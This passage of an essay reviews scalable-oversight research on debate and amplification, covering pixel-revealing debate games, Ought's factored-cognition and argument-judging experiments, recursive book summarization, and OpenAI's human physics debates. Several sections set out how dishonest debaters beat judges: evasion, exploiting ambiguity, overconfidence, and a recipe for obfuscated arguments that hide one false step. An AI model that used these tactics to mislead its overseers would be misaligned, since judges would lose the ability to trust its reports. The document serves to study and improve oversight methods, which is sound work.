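With four pixels, the honest player's win rate is 25.5 percentage points higher when the liar commits to a lie. An uncommitted liar can work towards a 9 and switch to a 4 if the honest player's pixels rule out the 9. Against a committed liar, the honest player can look for pixels that separate the true digit from that one lie. Commitment also reduces the advantage of moving second. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 68.4% of games when the liar began but only 51.0% when the honest player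 began, barely above the judge's accuracy with random pixels. With commitment, the honest player won 86.7% and 83.8%, respectively.

Commitment helps the honest player by letting it show different pixels against different lies. It also reduces the judge's choices in each game from ten to two, but Irving and colleagues played nine games for each image, one for every possible lie, and the liar won the image if any lie succeeded. If the same pixels appeared in all nine games, beating every lie would mean that the true digit scored highest of all ten, so having fewer choices would not help by itself. They also averaged three runs for each lie so that a liar with nine tries would not benefit from lucky searches. Without the averaging, the honest player still won 87.7% of the time with six pixels.

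The paper does not predict any of these figures, and it presents the refutation claim and the experiment together, so there is no earlier record to compare the figures with. But the direction of the result follows from the claim, and the effect of commitment follows from the argument for short debates, in which a debater who changes answers loses. Commitment was already part of the game's rules, and the designers did not add it to fix a failure.

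The result could also have counted against debate. The liar searched as hard as the honest player and had nine wrong digits to choose from. Debate nearly failed when the honest player moved first against an uncommitted liar. Even committed liars succeeded on about 11% of the images when the players revealed six pixels, mostly by passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rule about pen strokes was to blame, because an honest player who could reveal a blank pixel could show that part of the supposed 8 was missing. By Lakatos's standard this is a good kind of excuse, since it predicts that those lies will fail once the players may reveal blank pixels. Irving and colleagues did not report testing that prediction.

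The experiment does less to rule out rival explanations. The comparison with random pixels measures the judge's accuracy when nobody who has seen the image helps it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from having an informed player choose the pixels, with or without an opponent. To find out, the experimenters needed a condition in which one honest player chooses all the pixels. This player would probably do very well, because it could reveal any set of pixels that wins the uncommitted game for the honest player. A perfect lone player would therefore score at least 74.4% with six pixels.

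Debate could still be useful in that case, because in practice nobody knows whether a lone adviser is honest. The experiment therefore also needed a condition in which a liar chooses all the pixels. Suppose the judge were right 98% of the time with a lone honest player and 2% of the time with a lone liar (these numbers are also invented). If either player were equally likely, the judge would be right half the time, and debate's 88.9% would be a great improvement. Without these two conditions, we can't tell from the results how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

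Another rival explanation is that the debaters could show the judge only genuine pixels. A liar who claims that a 5 is an 8 has to argue from the pen strokes of a 5. The judge might usually find the truth under that rule even if lies are easy to defend in conversation, where a debater can make evidence up. The experiment thus corroborates a narrow form of the refutation claim, for near-perfect players who can select evidence but not invent it. Irving and colleagues did not claim much more, and wrote that "At this point debate is proposal only for the natural language case".

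### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues also built a website for the cat-or-dog game, which OpenAI staff played informally. The game resembles the digit game but uses ordinary language. Only the players see the photograph. They can say whatever they like and draw rectangles to show where things are, but each may reveal only one pixel per debate. Because people may prefer to be honest, Irving and colleagues recommend assigning the sides at random so that one player has to lie.

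One pixel is enough because a player seldom needs to reveal it. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the image shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing explanations for the surrounding area until they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel. Alice then reveals that pixel and wins. If Alice had lied about a colour, Bob could have revealed that pixel himself. Letting the lie pass would in effect have meant admitting that she was right.

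The players found it "extremely difficult to lie", as long as both sides knew how to play. This fits the refutation claim, and unlike the digit experiment, the game involved human judges and statements that could be false. But the games were informal, and the paper gives no count of games or wins and leaves proper experiments to later work. Human liars may also be slow to invent details, as Irving and Askell pointed out in 2019, and this would produce the same outcome. The game is more useful for showing how a debate can narrow a large disagreement to something a judge can check. Every dispute about a photograph can also be settled by a fact, which is not true of many questions. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could accept the result for cats and dogs and still doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions, where the judge may start from a mistaken moral sentiment.

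### Amplification on five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues ran the amplification experiment without human judges or helpers. They chose five tasks from computer science and wrote a program for each one that split its questions. The program took the place of the human *H*, and the model *X* learned from the answers the program assembled.

| Task | What *X* has to answer | Calls to the splitting program |
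|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling | Where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items, repeated up to 63 times | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | The value of a variable whose definition depends on other variables | 6,000 |
| Connected groups | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network | 24,000 |
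| Pattern sums | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

Shuffling shows most clearly how the splitting works. To find where an item ends up after 13 shuffles, the program uses *X* to find its position after six, uses *X* again to find where an item in that position would be after six more, and looks up the last shuffle directly. If *X* is right about six shuffles, the program gets the right answer for 13. *X* then learns to answer the question about 13 shuffles without any splitting, and the program can use it to answer questions about 26 or 27. Christiano and colleagues started with small versions of each task and made them larger whenever *X* predicted the assembled answers with at least 85% accuracy.

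For comparison, the researchers trained a model in the usual way on correct answers. *X* learned almost as fast, although it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation for each question. The main advantage of amplification was that it needed less outside help. The usual method needed tens of millions of correct answers, at least 400 for every call that amplification made to the splitting program.

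Christiano and colleagues hoped that training would be stable, but it might not have been. *X* learns from answers that it helped to produce, so a mistake on questions about six shuffles can spread to questions about 13 and then 27. The shortest-path task adds another risk. The program uses *X*'s own distance estimates to choose between the first step *X* suggests and an alternative, so a bad estimate could have made the next one worse. In the detailed results for shuffling, *X* was always a little less accurate than the combination of splitter and model that it was imitating, and that combination was a little less accurate than *X* was on questions one level easier. *X* still learned to answer the harder questions. Amplification therefore passed a real test of whether it can train a model without correct answers.

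DeepMind's Go programs had already learned by imitating a stronger version of themselves, but they could rely on the rules of Go to decide who had won. In the amplification experiment, only the way the splitter divided questions and combined answers defined what *X* was supposed to learn. Christiano and colleagues presented this as their contribution. The Go programs' earlier success may make the experiment's success less surprising, but it does not fully account for it.

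By Mayo's standard, the experiment by Christiano and colleagues did not test the decomposition claim, and they did not say it did. They chose tasks that they knew how to split and wrote correct instructions for splitting them, so if *X* answered the pieces correctly, the whole answer had to be correct. Someone who believes that people cannot usefully split hard questions would have expected the same result.

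The saving in outside help bears on their prediction that learning to split questions takes much less help than learning to answer them. That prediction could have failed here, because the model that imitates the splitter might have needed millions of demonstrations. But the rule for the shuffling task fits on one line, so the result may show only that short rules are easy to learn. A person comparing two transit designs has no such rule to follow. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments also gave no information about "whether it would be feasible to learn messy real world decompositions". To test the decomposition claim, researchers had to replace the program with people and give them questions that nobody already knew how to split.

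## Amplification: can hard questions be answered by splitting them up?

Ought, a non-profit research organization, was running experiments of this kind by 2018. Its researchers called the subject factored cognition, and they wanted to know whether people can solve complex problems by dividing them into tasks so self-contained that someone can do one without knowing what the others are for. A person helping with a physics problem, for example, would not need to know that it was about physics. This condition is stricter than the decomposition claim, which doesn't require the helpers to be so isolated.

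### Ten minutes per programmer

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment that Ought ran from September to November 2018. It was based on an idea by Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then handed the notes and code to a player who had not seen them. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that take some insight and a working program to solve. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone.

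The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the problems got five turns or fewer. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that nobody found in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document of earlier attempts. The same participant made the most progress when someone had left a clear job that didn't require understanding the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

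Ought had expected relays to be slower than one person working alone, and they probably were, although nobody compared the two rigorously. Goldhaber, who led the project, later said that he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame, and that little could be concluded. This is Duhem's difficulty again, because too many auxiliary assumptions were left unchecked.

To test the decomposition claim, however, the relay should be compared with one programmer who has only ten minutes. If Ought's estimate of the solo times is right, the four successes were beyond what most players could have done in a single turn. That is weak evidence that people with very little time can usefully combine their work. It is weaker evidence about isolated helpers, because relay players could read the whole problem and everyone's notes. Ought (2018) described the relay software as a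 way to find out how people divide work when they don't have to use a tree of questions and answers.

### From doing the work to checking it

Ought's main software, Mosaic, did impose such a tree. In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to split up tasks and asked them to split up the evaluation of answers instead. For example, they would decide which of two lists of the nouns in a sentence was better, rather than list the nouns themselves. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Any interesting task had turned out to need an extremely large tree of subtasks. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and if experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding those answers from small pieces. Demonstrations also give a model something to imitate but don't measure how bad a poor imitation is,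 whereas a choice between two answers can serve as a reward.

Large trees of subquestions are a bigger problem for experiments with people than for amplification itself. In amplification, a trained model takes over the lower levels, but Ought's participants had no such model and had to work through the whole tree.

The new experiments looked more like debate. Two experts read a music review and gave rival answers to a question, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. One expert was honest and the other tried to mislead. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. The experts gave rival answers to each of these questions, and a new judge chose between them in the same way. This continued until a judge could decide without asking more questions. The experts could not lie about quotations from the review or where they appeared.

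By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. The trees also grew too large. With six questions per judge, three levels would produce 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions. One tree was still unfinished after 22 people had worked on 195 assignments over more than two months. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies were specific to the rules of this game and to questions about music reviews. Its staff decided to design the strategies themselves. So that trees would finish, they also let the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest, which is close to the 2018 debate game.

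Ought also tried to train a language model to split questions by learning from people, which is the job *H*′ does in amplification. For example, to work out how many cells a certain tiny frog has, a person might divide the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on examples in a rigid format, matched the human steps 15% of the time. Ought called this weak evidence that the approach might be promising. The figure is hard to interpret because a split that differs from a person's may still be good. It also doesn't show whether splitting takes fewer examples to learn than answering, because nobody measured how many correct answers the model would have needed to learn the task directly.

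### Judging an argument one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports a smaller experiment that gave clearer numbers. It reduced the task to argument trees of one or two levels about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert who had read a review wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the step led from subclaims to the main claim, they were told to assume the subclaims were true. The tree counted as true only if every step passed.

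Ought collected 2,722 judgments. It compared the two-level trees with a shorter version, in which quotations supported the claim directly, and with the claim alone.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to judge | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
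| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The judges did better than the 51% they would have scored by calling every claim false, so the arguments helped them somewhat. The last two columns, which are the relevant ones for splitting, differ by four percentage points, but with about fifty claims each figure has a standard error of nearly seven points. Some judges of the longer trees could also read more text than judges of the shorter ones. Ought acknowledged that the results did not show a significant difference between one level and two.

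Even the modest gain over no argument depends on choices that Ought made after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought needed a rule for combining their estimates. For the two-level trees, the best rule took nearly the lowest estimate any judge gave and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. Three other rules gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%. The experts who wrote the claims were Ought employees, and Ought had told them to pick claims that suited a two-level tree.

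One mistake was accepting a false claim that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the film's characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The full review makes clear that they are older, but the evidence is scattered across it, and the second expert had a 200-character limit for a rebuttal. Judges also tended to miss what an argument left out. For example, one main claim said that a reviewer was glad about a banned film's political message, but the subclaims showed only that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading. True claims failed for a similar reason, since a critic may make a film sound good over a whole paragraph without saying so in any one sentence.

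Ought concluded that step-by-step judging can distinguish some good arguments from bad ones but is brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps. The experiment is a weak test by the three questions from the philosophy of science. Nobody fixed the scoring rule beforehand, and the improvement over no argument could come from the quotations rather than the splitting. But the result could have gone against splitting, and nearly did, since a second level added almost nothing. Ought planned larger trees, up to five levels deep, and better controls. A reader later asked under *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a forum post summarizing the result, whether this had been the final experiment, since it did not seem very conclusive and no more updates had appeared.

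Ought turned to language models instead. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, and Byun and Stuhlmüller, who both worked at Ought, have described building a research assistant called Elicit on models of this kind. In its *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought called itself an applied AI lab that took "a product-driven approach to AI alignment". It was still interested in splitting up questions, and Stuhlmüller, its co-founder, argued that one purpose of Elicit was to learn how to train powerful AI through decomposition.

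### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI meanwhile tried splitting on a real-world task, and this time trained a model on the results. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, so a program cut each book into passages for the model to summarize. The program then joined the summaries of neighbouring passages, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarized the result. They repeated this step until only one summary was left. If each level shortens the text tenfold, a 100,000-word book shrinks to 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100. To help the model follow the story, the program also showed it summaries of earlier parts.

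People provided the training data without reading the books. Each labeller saw either a passage or a series of the model's own summaries, and either wrote a summary of that text or chose the better of two written by the model. Labellers were told to compare a summary only with the text it was made from, even if that text misrepresented the book. Reading whole books to judge the summaries would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement. The model first learned to imitate the labellers' summaries, then learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that predicted which summary labellers would prefer.

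For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% a 5. Labellers sometimes gave human summaries the same scores, but on average the model's summaries scored much lower than people's.

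The more important result for amplification is that training on judgements of parts improved summaries of whole books. People who had read the books rated summaries by the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, clearly higher after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone. Labels from the opening section of each book were enough to produce this improvement. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models trained by reinforcement learning had more data. But in a separate test on single passages, with a smaller model and equal numbers of labels, reinforcement learning also did better once there were enough labels.

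Wu and colleagues also found that errors built up. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single step. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A labeller who compares the next-level summary with this one cannot notice the mistake. Small details could also survive into the final summary. An imitation-trained model's summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* includes two sentences about a woman called Laura who has breast cancer. Many summaries read like a list of events.

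Training on the upper levels didn't fix this. Labels from the whole tree gave no better results than labels from the opening section, and the last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected this was partly because the model's summaries were also its input one level up. Each round of training changes the summaries, so the model then works from text unlike the text it trained on, and the same could happen in amplification.

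Wu and colleagues regarded their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. A program did the splitting, so the experiment could not show whether people can do it. One copy of the model could not read a novel at all, so it is not surprising that many copies did better. The riskier prediction was that people who see only parts of a task can guide a model to do the whole task well. They might have improved the model's paragraphs without improving its book summaries. The book summaries did improve, so the prediction passed a real test, but only up to a quality well below that of summaries by human readers.

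### Splitting questions for a language model

In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought had a person do the splitting. A developer started with a simple procedure for answering questions about scientific papers, looked for the step that caused wrong answers, split or rewrote that step, and tried again. For the medical tasks, the starting procedure was Elicit's existing method, which picked the most relevant paragraph and asked a model from the GPT-3 family to answer from it. The researchers scored the final procedures on papers they had held back.

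| Question about a paper | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Did the clinical trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 55% | 86% |
| How many participants kept to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

Some of this improvement did not depend on clever splitting. For the placebo question, the developers wrote a chain of steps that mirrored their own reasoning. The model identified the groups in the trial, described each one, and asked whether any of them looked like a placebo group and whether participants could tell which group they were in. This chain contributed almost nothing, and nearly all the gain came from asking the same simple question about every paragraph and combining the answers. A search for words such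 as "placebo" and "open-label" did about as well, with 94%, though it could describe the placebo correctly in only 10% of cases. For the question about keeping to the treatment, the difficulty was mostly in finding the right passages. When the researchers gave the original method those passages, its accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, which is higher than the final procedure achieved.

Reppert and colleagues included a comparison close to the one the decomposition claim requires. When they put the paper into the prompt and asked the model once, it classified 69% of the trials correctly and described 30% of the placebos, compared with 98% and 65% for many calls arranged by a person. The developers could not have fitted the procedure to the test papers, which were new. This supports the modest form of the decomposition claim for a weak model that had trouble with long documents. But splitting may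 only have made up for that trouble, in which case the advantage should shrink as models get better at reading. The developers could also see which steps failed because they always had the correct answers, and amplification is supposed to work without those answers.

The research group EleutherAI tested step-by-step answering without long documents. GPT-3 worked out arithmetic expressions with nested brackets, either in one go or one step at a time. With one level of nesting, it got 15% right in one go and 66% step by step. With three levels, it got 1.6% and 17%. Splitting the problems up helped at every level, but accuracy still fell quickly with more nesting because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

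As far as the published experiments show, nobody has yet run the full loop of amplification on a real task, with people splitting the questions and a model learning to answer them directly, round after round. Ought and OpenAI ran only parts of it in these projects. Ought's participants split tasks, but no model was trained on the results. Wu and colleagues trained a model over several rounds, but a program did the splitting. They did not train a model to go straight from a book to its summary, which they said would have required a model that could read a whole book at once. Reppert and colleagues had people design the splits but did not train a model to replace the finished procedure.

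### Rewarding answers instead of steps

Reppert and colleagues contrasted their approach, supervising the steps of a model's work, with training the model on outcomes, where only the result earns a reward. They thought splitting tasks up worked better in 2023 because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They predicted that training on outcomes would "eventually crush" their approach in performance unless tools for supervising the steps improved a great deal.

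AI companies have since trained reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Much of this training rewards final answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. This looks like what Reppert and colleagues predicted. The models learned to divide up problems without a person showing them how or coordinating several copies, so they arguably bypassed the decomposition claim.

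One can also argue that reasoning models support the idea of splitting up hard questions, since they do better by working in steps. Reppert and colleagues cite two earlier results that favour this reading, although neither is about reasoning models. Wies and colleagues (2022) showed that training a model on the intermediate steps lets it learn some problems that it cannot learn directly. Press and colleagues (2022) found that a model got about 40% of questions wrong even when it had answered all their subquestions correctly, and that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning.

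These results support the idea that working in steps makes a model more capable, but in amplification, splitting a question also has to supply the training signal. A reasoning model can see all its earlier work and learns from a reliable checker. A person comparing two transit designs has no such checker, so the success of reasoning models in mathematics doesn't show whether splitting would help that person supervise a model. Reasoning models have removed one practical reason for splitting, which was that it was the only way to get good answers to complex questions. Reppert and colleagues wanted to supervise the steps for another reason, which still applies. They worried that a model rewarded for results would learn to produce forecasts and policy advice that look systematic but are worse in ways that are hard to measure.

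### Problems that may not split

The same objection to amplification arises with the film reviews and the novels. A helper that has seen only part of a text may need to know the whole to judge which details matter. Wu and colleagues gave the example of a mystery in which an early detail turns out to be important at the end, after the summary of the early chapter has already left it out. Another novel might be about two people slowly falling in love, but show this through hints that are each too small for a chapter summary.

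Asking better questions would partly solve this. Wu and colleagues' program cut up every book in the same mechanical way, but a person who has reached the end of a mystery could send a helper back to chapter three to look for a pair of gloves. Christiano and colleagues thought that people could often split a question about a hundred-page document without reading it all, looking up small parts as needed. For the love story, a person could ask whether each passage shows how the two characters feel about each other, much as Reppert and colleagues asked every paragraph about a placebo, but someone would have to suspect a love story first. Wu and colleagues expected that learning how to split the task would solve some of these problems, but perhaps not all.

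Ought answered that larger trees would leave room for indirect evidence. A supporter could add that a person who thinks about a problem for years also works through one small question at a time. But that person remembers the earlier answers and gradually comes to understand the problem, while a new helper has to be told everything that matters. In the relay experiment, passing on this information sometimes took the whole ten minutes. Copies of a model can read much faster than people, so they may need far less time for this, though experiments with people cannot establish how much less.

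An Ought executive who posts as jungofthewon thought that collecting examples for and against splitting questions up could become an "endless and uninteresting game". She suggested that researchers instead discuss how to learn from results, including what it would mean to register an experiment in advance. Registering a test of the decomposition claim would mean choosing the questions before anyone knows how to split them, and giving a lone helper the same time and the same amount of text as each member of the team. Researchers would also have to say beforehand how small an advantage for the team would count as failure.

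## OpenAI's human debates and the problem of obfuscated arguments

A team at OpenAI set a standard of this sort for debate in late 2019, requiring judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first six months of this work. In each debate, one person honestly defended the right answer and another defended a clearly worse answer by any means they liked. The team wanted rules under which the honest debater would reliably win, and changed the rules each time a dishonest debater found a way around them.

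### Physics puzzles before lay judges

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of physical concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that same weight of water. The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that the debaters could reliably get right, and that no single argument would settle. They gave up on a question about a slinky because videos showed what it did but none of the debaters could explain why. They had also tried debates about a text from which the judge saw only quotations, but they preferred physics because it made judges deal with unfamiliar concepts.

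At first the team planned to show transcripts to paid online workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines: how often judges were right before reading anything, and how often they were right after reading a single explanation, which might defend the right or the wrong answer. The workers rushed, so the team switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably. Barnes and colleagues decided they could not rely on a small statistical advantage for honesty, so they dropped the baselines and adopted the 90% target.

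This let the team try out new rules faster, but it removed a useful comparison. The single-explanation baseline is close to consultancy, and without it the team could not tell whether having an opponent helped. The team also published no count of debates and no win rates. Its reports describe how debates failed. This is mostly engineering feedback, but one of the failures is directly relevant to the refutation claim.

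### How the liars won

In the early debates, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and liars often won by being evasive. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice had frozen unevenly. The liar pretended not to understand what "density varying" meant and asked a new question instead of answering. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

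The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters made two to four short claims and then objected to each other's. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

The new format exposed a problem with ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If the ice and air together displaced more water, it would spill over, but their combined displacement doesn't increase. The liar could choose whichever meaning supported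 the claim being challenged, and the honest debater had 250 characters to explain this to someone who didn't know the physics.

The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy does not know which claim the debater will attack later, so it cannot adapt its answer. If it commits to one meaning, the honest debater attacks the claim that fails under that meaning. If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Saving a copy is easy with an AI system, but human debaters instead went back to the original statement and replayed the debate whenever an answer came as a surprise. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time.

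The team kept adding rules in 2020. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano list the tactics they had encountered by that December and how they responded.

| Dishonest tactic | Rule added |
|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers and changing the subject | Rounds of explicit claims, with one dispute carried forward |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
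| Using a phrase with two meanings | Cross-examination |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next dispute costs a small part of the score |
| Claiming 99.99% certainty when 98% is right | Debaters score by the accuracy of their probabilities |

The last rule is needed because the overconfident debater would look better in 98% of cases. With a suitable scoring rule, that debater loses more points in total from the other 2% than they gain from the 98%.

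The team also checked some of its assumptions about its judges. Online judges had been inattentive or had reasoned badly, so new judges had to answer all five questions on a reasoning test correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, to make sure the debate questions would be hard for them.

Cross-examination meets part of Lakatos's standard because it leads to the new prediction that liars will stop winning through ambiguity. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several practical examples, but gave no figures.

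### One wrong step in a hundred

None of these rules dealt with a problem that first appeared in 2019, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because it would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But she couldn't find the mistake in the argument, and under the rules an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

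Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is wrong. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but neither debater knows which step is wrong. In the debate about counting primes, Bob could count the primes in each half of the range, so he always pursued the half with the mistake. Here the honest debater has to guess which half contains it. After about seven halvings, one step is left for the judge to check, and 99 times out of 100 the judge finds nothing wrong with it.

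Now suppose the honest debater has an argument with 100 steps, all correct. The liar claims that it contains a mistake that is hard to find. The judge checks one step and finds it correct. This result is only 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01 times as probable if the argument is sound as it is if one step is wrong, so the judge has learned almost nothing. If each new debate led to a random step, the judge would need 299 debates to have a 95% chance of finding a single error. Reading all 100 steps would be better, but with a million steps that would be impossible too.

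Telling judges to distrust long arguments would not help, because honest arguments are often long too. Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of the physics questions and reached about 30 statements with less than half of the argument complete. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be 99% confident about a single statement.

A liar can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where the error is. To defend a false claim *F*, the liar picks a statement *A* that neither debater can settle and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. If *A* is as likely to be true as not, the two are equally suspect. The liar can split both assertions in a similar way, and seven rounds of splitting give 128 statements, one of which is false. In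 physics debates, the liar looks for relevant-sounding claims that have about an even chance of being true. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

### What survives of the refutation claim

The PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues still holds, because debaters with unlimited computing power would find the false statement among the 128 or any larger number. For debaters with limited computing power, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These conclusions have a short written proof that a fast judge can check, possibly using random numbers. MA is close to NP, the class that a single adviser with written evidence can already handle. Most of the theoretical benefit of a second debater therefore depended on unlimited computing power.

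With an obfuscated argument, lying is easier than refuting the lie. The liar follows a simple recipe, while the honest debater has to settle questions that the liar chose because neither debater could settle them. A liar's win is also harder than usual to blame on a weak opponent, because a more capable honest debater could settle *A*, but an equally capable liar would have picked a harder *A*. This is strong evidence against the refutation claim as a general claim about evenly matched debaters of limited ability.

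Barnes and Christiano thought judges could still trust two kinds of argument: those short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, and robust ones, whose conclusions fail only if many steps are wrong. If the conclusion of a 100-step argument fails only when at least 20 steps are wrong, checking ten random steps will expose a bad argument about 90% of the time. But they believed that many important decisions do not rest on either kind. For example, a physicist may be right to be 90% confident in an answer because of long experience, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

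The people who reported this problem had spent well over a year trying to make debate work, and one of them had co-written the original proposal, so they had little reason to exaggerate it. Irving and others had already pointed out that finding the best reply might take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people could create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language. Their evidence consists of worked examples, which show that such lies are possible but not how often a debater trained to win would use them. They did not systematically ask other experts to look for the errors, and they were less sure that obfuscation was useful in free-text debates, where liars had easier tactics.

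Amplification has a similar weakness. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and the result can look just like a sound answer to someone who sees only the top of the tree.

### Writing the whole argument out

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate to address the problem of obfuscated arguments. In this method, neither the honest debater nor the judge needs unlimited computing power. The debaters must write out the full reasoning behind an answer in steps that a person could check. Because each step is small enough to judge by itself, a dishonest debater can no longer rely on a large claim that nobody can settle. The honest debater reads through the steps and points to the wrong one, and the judge checks only that step.

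Under this guarantee, the honest side can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. For instance, a person training a model to write legal contracts would need to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. The 2023 paper also covers human judgements that vary at random from one occasion to the next.

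This guarantee assumes that a debater can write out all its reasoning in a form people can check. A model may reach an answer by a short route that people cannot follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post from 2024, explains that the version people can follow may be far too long for the model to produce. So the repair is limited to arguments short enough to write out, which Barnes and Christiano had already exempted from the problem in 2020. They had even suggested that both debaters write out their entire proofs and let a trained model look for mistakes. The 2023 paper added a proof that very few human judgements are enough.

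In 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how little of a debate a judge needs to read. Suppose the answer comes from a computation with *s* elementary logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob gives the location of one he says is wrong. The judge reads that location, the operation's two inputs and its result, a total of log₂ *s* + 3 bits. That is 23 bits for about a million operations, and doubling the length of the computation adds one more. The same method gives the general result for PSPACE, where the number of bits is also logarithmic. This is hard to improve on, since the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question.

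But the general result assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find the error. It shows that the judge's time need not be the obstacle, but it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Judging a disputed sentence about an iceberg is also much harder than reading a bit of a formal transcript.

By Lakatos's standard, doubly-efficient debate leads to a new prediction about people. Judges who check one step should do as well on a written argument of a thousand steps as on one of ten, if the honest debater can read all of it. Nobody appears to have tested this with people or with language models. The 2026 result is about how much work judging takes and yields no prediction about whether honest debaters win.

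### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to avoid writing everything out. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the error. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. The debaters split that subclaim in the same way, and so on until a person judges the last one. At each level, the estimates for the parts have to agree with the estimate for the whole, or the prover can win points from the inconsistency.

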